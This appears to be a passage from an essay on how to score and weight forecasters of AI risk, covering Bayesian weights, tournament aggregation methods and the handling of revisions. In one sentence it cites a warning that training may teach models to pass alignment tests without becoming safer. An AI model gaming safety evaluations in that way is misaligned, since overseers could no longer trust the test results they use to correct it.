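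Suppose an analyst who puts the probability of a threat at 3% sees alarming evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The analyst should revise to 11%. A second analyst, who also starts at 3% but has learned to distrust their own caution, treats the ratio as 16 and revises to 33%. If equally strong reassuring evidence then arrives, the first analyst returns to 3%, and so does the second, who exaggerates that evidence too. Both final estimates are correct, but anyone who acted on the 33% estimate would have spent far too much.

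Correcting a common bias can still be worthwhile. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found widespread overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, and two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. Other research has also found underconfidence among intelligence analysts, so trainers need to test which way a group errs before training it and test again afterwards.

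The surprises of 2026 put pressure on analysts of AI threats to revise their forecasts upwards. An employer who criticises analysts only for missing dangers will get analysts who treat every incident as a turning point. The biological evidence pointed both ways within about a year, so a reader can check whether an analyst who raised their forecast after the virology test also lowered it a little after the novice trial.

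### Questions that resolve sooner

To judge a threat analyst within a few years, a reader needs forecasts of events that are more common than catastrophes and help show how likely catastrophes are. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. Readers can't score a claim that a risk is "low", but an analyst can give probabilities for the steps that would lead to harm.

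*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, turns the results of AI tests, step by step, into an estimate of annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. When an analyst sets out the steps like this, critics can dispute one of them without having to argue about the total. Six experts and five superforecasters also gave their own low, middle and high estimates alongside the author's.

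A forecast with a date can still be too vague to judge. *AI and Biological Risk* forecast that by late 2025 AI would be able to support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. The novice trial counts somewhat against this, but it tested earlier models, and "support" could mean many things. A better question would be whether, by the end of 2027, a randomised trial with at least 150 novices will find that AI at least doubles the share who complete a stated set of tasks.

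Analysts can also forecast failures of safeguards. Anthropic's classifier gap lasted eleven months, and the January break-in went undetected for about seven months. An analyst could give a probability that, within the next year, a company will disclose a safeguard failure that went unnoticed for more than 30 days. Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months, so analysts can also forecast its next rating and whether an outside reviewer will agree with it.

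An analyst's conclusion about automated research can depend on which indicator they use. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% and 50.3% for two earlier models, but it was ahead by only about a month of ordinary progress on Anthropic's general index of ability. An analyst who waits for both results can cite whichever supports their view. Indicators can also stop being informative, as Anthropic's research tests did, and Cotra warns that training may teach models to do well on alignment tests without making them safer.

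A good indicator can still provide far more evidence than a year without a catastrophe. Suppose the analyst who puts the annual risk at 1% gives a 10% chance that the next novice trial will find a fivefold effect, while the analyst who puts it at 3% gives a 40% chance. Finding the effect would shift the odds towards the second analyst by a factor of 4. Not finding it would shift them towards the first by a factor of 1.5, about as much as 20 years without a catastrophe. Neither result would settle which analyst is right about catastrophe, because someone can be wrong about what novices can do in a laboratory and still be right about the overall risk.

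## Deciding how much weight to give a forecaster

Once some of a forecaster's questions have resolved, a reader can start using Bayes' rule to turn the record into a weight. The reader begins with some degree of trust in each forecaster and multiplies it by the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

Suppose Anna and Ben answered the same three questions on the same dates, and gave these probabilities to the outcomes that occurred:

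| Question | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.084 | 0.160 |

A reader who trusted them equally at the start should now give Anna 0.084 / (0.084 + 0.160), or 34% of the weight, and Ben 66%. If Anna then gives a new event a 30% chance and Ben gives it 60%, the weighted forecast is about 50%. A reader who had trusted Anna twice as much as Ben at the start would still favour her, by 51% to 49%.

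Three questions are very few. Anna had 68% of the weight after the first two and lost her lead on the third. If she had given that outcome 1% instead of 20%, her weight would have fallen to 3%. This is because the logarithm of each product is the sum of that person's log scores, and the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

A reader who uses this method, starting with equal trust in both forecasters and recalculating the weights after every question, will never have a total log score more than 0.69 worse than the better forecaster's, however many questions there are. The probability the reader gave to the whole series of outcomes is the average of the two forecasters' products, which is at least half of the larger one, and the logarithm of one half is −0.69.

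Its weakness is that it assumes one of the two forecasters has the right probabilities. If one forecaster gave 65% to what happened on each of fifty questions and the other gave 60%, the first would end up with 98% of the weight. That is far too much for such a small advantage, since the other forecaster may know things that the first doesn't.

### The same dates and separate questions

Suppose Anna gave her 20% on the third question in March, and Ben didn't answer until September, when Anna had also reached 80%. If the reader uses the September forecasts for both, Anna's product becomes 0.336 and her weight 68%. Comparing her March forecast with Ben's September one would give him credit for six months of news.

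Multiplying the forecasts from every day would also be a mistake, because a question that stayed open for 200 days would count as 200 outcomes. The reader can choose one date per question or use each person's time-averaged log score, which counts each question once.

Related questions cause a similar problem. Suppose one unexpectedly good model settles twelve questions about test scores, and that Ben gave each outcome 60% while Anna gave it 40%. Multiplying the ratios of their probabilities for all twelve favours Ben by a factor of 130, which gives him 99% of the weight. But after seeing the first few results, both would have been nearly sure of the rest, so the later results are little evidence of who is better. If the twelve amount to a single question, the factor is only 1.5 and Ben's weight is 60%.

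Most cases fall somewhere between. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this, in which r is the typical correlation between questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.5, twelve questions count as about 1.8 unrelated ones, and Ben gets 68% of the weight. The survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025 included ten of the questions discussed earlier. On the same assumption, doing well on all ten is about as much evidence of skill as doing well on two unrelated questions.

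### How aggregation systems weight people

Organisations that combine many people's forecasts seldom use pure Bayesian weights. Pavel Atanasov and others tested an alternative in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events, either by trading in a prediction market or by stating probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. The team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and adjusted the final probabilities. The polls had their largest advantage early in long questions, which is when most readers of AI forecasts need help. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the weights also drew on people's behaviour.

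The Good Judgment Project's third season shows roughly what each ingredient can add. The project asked 535 people in a prediction market to state a probability whenever they placed an order, and combined those probabilities on 113 yes-or-no questions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with weights for past accuracy | 0.217 |
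| The same, moved away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

Dropping old forecasts helped about as much as weighting people by skill. The weights also partly reflected how often people revised, but the project gave one figure for skill and frequency combined, so the separate value of frequency is unknown. The final advantage over the market could be due to chance, and the forecasters could see the market price when they stated their probabilities.

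The project gave much more weight to people with more accurate records. It assigned each person a number from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, then raised it to the fourth power, so someone in the middle of that range had about an eleventh of the best forecaster's weight. Such steep weights make sense only when people have answered enough questions for the ranking to be reliable.

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) found in the tournament's first year that old forecasts should lose most of their weight within days. That suits a tournament in which hundreds of people revise every week, but for AI timelines it would give almost all the weight to whoever published last. A reader should instead ask whether important evidence has come out since the forecast. At the end of 2026, an AGI forecast from before METR's November report is out of date unless the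 forecaster has looked at the report and kept the forecast unchanged.

Ungar and colleagues also found that moving the average away from 50% helped more than anything else they did to it. If half of a group knows nothing and says 50%, while the other half has good reason to say 90%, the average is 70%, which is too low. With the formula that the project used in its third season, 70% becomes 84%:

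0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84

The step helped much less in the third season, perhaps because weighting by past accuracy had already reduced the influence of people who knew little. It also helps less when everyone has the same information. Ungar and colleagues note that if all the forecasters agree, it may be best not to adjust at all. AI forecasters mostly read the same reports, so anyone who averages their probabilities should adjust the result little, if at all.

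Metaculus has combined forecasts in similar ways, according to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*. Its community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. A separate Metaculus prediction also weights people by past performance and moves the result towards 0% or 100%.

### When few questions have resolved

A short record contains a lot of luck, so the reader should adjust the forecaster's score towards the group's average. The size of the adjustment depends on how well past scores predict later ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, report a correlation of 0.74 between people's accuracy on two random halves of their questions, but only about 0.45 between one season and the next.

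We can turn these figures into a rule if we assume that each half had about 56 questions, that a season's record was about as long, and that all questions are independent and equally informative. The first correlation then implies keeping n / (n + 20) of a forecaster's lead over the group, where n is the number of resolved questions. The second is about 0.6 times the first, so a reader who wants to predict next year's accuracy should keep

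0.6 × n / (n + 20)

Nadia has two resolved questions and an average Brier score of 0.10. Paul has fifty and an average of 0.30. The group averaged 0.40 on both sets. By the formula, the reader should keep 5.5% of Nadia's lead over the group and 43% of Paul's.

Revision habits can improve the starting point. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who revised one standard deviation more often than average had Brier scores about 0.03 better. For a frequent reviser, the reader can therefore pull the record towards 0.37 instead of 0.40:

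| | Nadia | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions | 2 | 50 |
| Brier score so far | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Expected score with average habits | 0.384 | 0.357 |
| Expected score if they revise often | 0.355 | 0.340 |

If Nadia and Paul have the same revision habits, Paul has the better expected score, although Nadia's raw score is much better. Revising often improves Nadia's expected score by almost the full 0.03 but Paul's by only 0.017, because his record already reflects much of what his habits would reveal. If Nadia revises often and Paul's habits are average, their expected scores are equal, and they deserve about equal weight. This assumes that AI forecasters differ from each other about as much as the tournament's volunteers did, which nobody has checked.

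A later US government tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, partly supports giving habits more weight early on. Among volunteers in 2018, until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts people had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past scores did. In 2019 the forecasters were paid workers who had to make at least five forecasts per session, and past scores were the better predictor by the time 20 questions had resolved. Frequency is probably informative when it reflects voluntary effort. A group that reissues its AI timeline every quarter should therefore get little credit for the schedule alone, and more for an unscheduled revision when the evidence justifies one.

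Readers can also look for substitutes for a long record, such as a test of forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a short one that predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's performance elsewhere, according to *The forecasting proficiency test*. A reader hiring an analyst could ask candidates to take it, but couldn't reasonably ask a well-known AI forecaster to do so.

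Another substitute is how close someone's forecasts are to the consensus. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that the closeness of people's first forecasts to the consensus had a correlation of 0.52 with their accuracy on other questions, compared with 0.32 for how often they revised. They expect such measures to be the most useful ones in tournaments about existential risk, where some questions last a century, but accept that these measures may miss accurate people with unusual views. Closeness to the consensus is therefore a reasonable way to choose a panel, unless the aim is to find the few people who see something the others have missed.

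### Three uses of trust

So far this section has discussed how much weight to give a forecaster's number. A reader may also want a forecaster to watch for change or explain why it is happening, and the best forecaster for one of these jobs may be poor at another.

A reader deciding whether to accept a forecaster's current number should rely mainly on past accuracy. It is best to score people's late forecasts on each question, because their quality is more consistent. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that the correlation between accuracy on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other was 0.83 for last forecasts and 0.68 for first ones. People's ratings of their own expertise had no correlation with accuracy. Even fifty resolved questions about next year are weak evidence for a forecast about 2040, so the weights for such a forecast should be closer to equal than the formula makes them.

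Someone who uses a forecaster to watch for change doesn't need its first forecast to be good. The relevant evidence is how long the forecaster took to make each revision, whether the revision improved on the consensus at the time, and how often the forecaster later reversed it. Too much movement is a bad sign. When Atanasov and Himmelstein applied Augenblick and Rabin's test to individuals, those whose forecasts moved too much tended to be less accurate on other questions, with a correlation of 0.30.

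A reader can use a revision without adopting the number. When Omar went from 20% to 50%, he treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who was at 40% and hadn't yet seen that evidence could apply the same ratio:

2/3 × 4 = 8/3, or 73%

If Omar's record shows that he tends to overreact, the reader could use a ratio of 2 instead and go to 57%. If the reader has already accounted for the evidence, Omar's revision is a reason to check how far they moved their own forecast, not to move it again.

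Relying on a forecaster's explanation requires evidence about the explanation itself. In two studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, people were more accurate if their written reasons compared the question with similar past cases (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32) or weighed opposing considerations (0.20 and 0.28). People who wrote more about the future were less accurate. These features help identify good forecasters, but they can't show that a particular explanation is true. A forecast can be right even if the stated reason is wrong or isn't the real one.

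A better test of an explanation is whether it implies something else the reader can check, as Tadepalli's doubts about METR's estimate do. Readers should also give a forecaster's technical knowledge more weight when judging the explanation than when judging the number. Tests of political knowledge barely predicted accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, but a researcher who trains models may understand why they fail and still be bad at estimating how likely they are to fail.

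The AI Futures Project responded to METR's report quickly and candidly. That is a good reason to watch the group for changes in its forecasts, but a much weaker reason to adopt its forecast for 2027, because few of its long-range forecasts have resolved. Its explanation relies on METR's estimate and is no more trustworthy than that estimate.

### Revisions that deserve no extra weight

A dramatic reversal should earn nothing for its size, because the scores already give credit for any gain in accuracy.

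Readers should compare changes in odds, not percentage points, so that they don't give forecasters less weight for having had little to revise. Moving from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, as does moving from 95% to about 99%.

Changing a definition shouldn't count as revising a forecast. The reader should keep scoring the old forecast on the old question. Otherwise the forecaster could escape a bad forecast by rewording it and also get credit for being open-minded.
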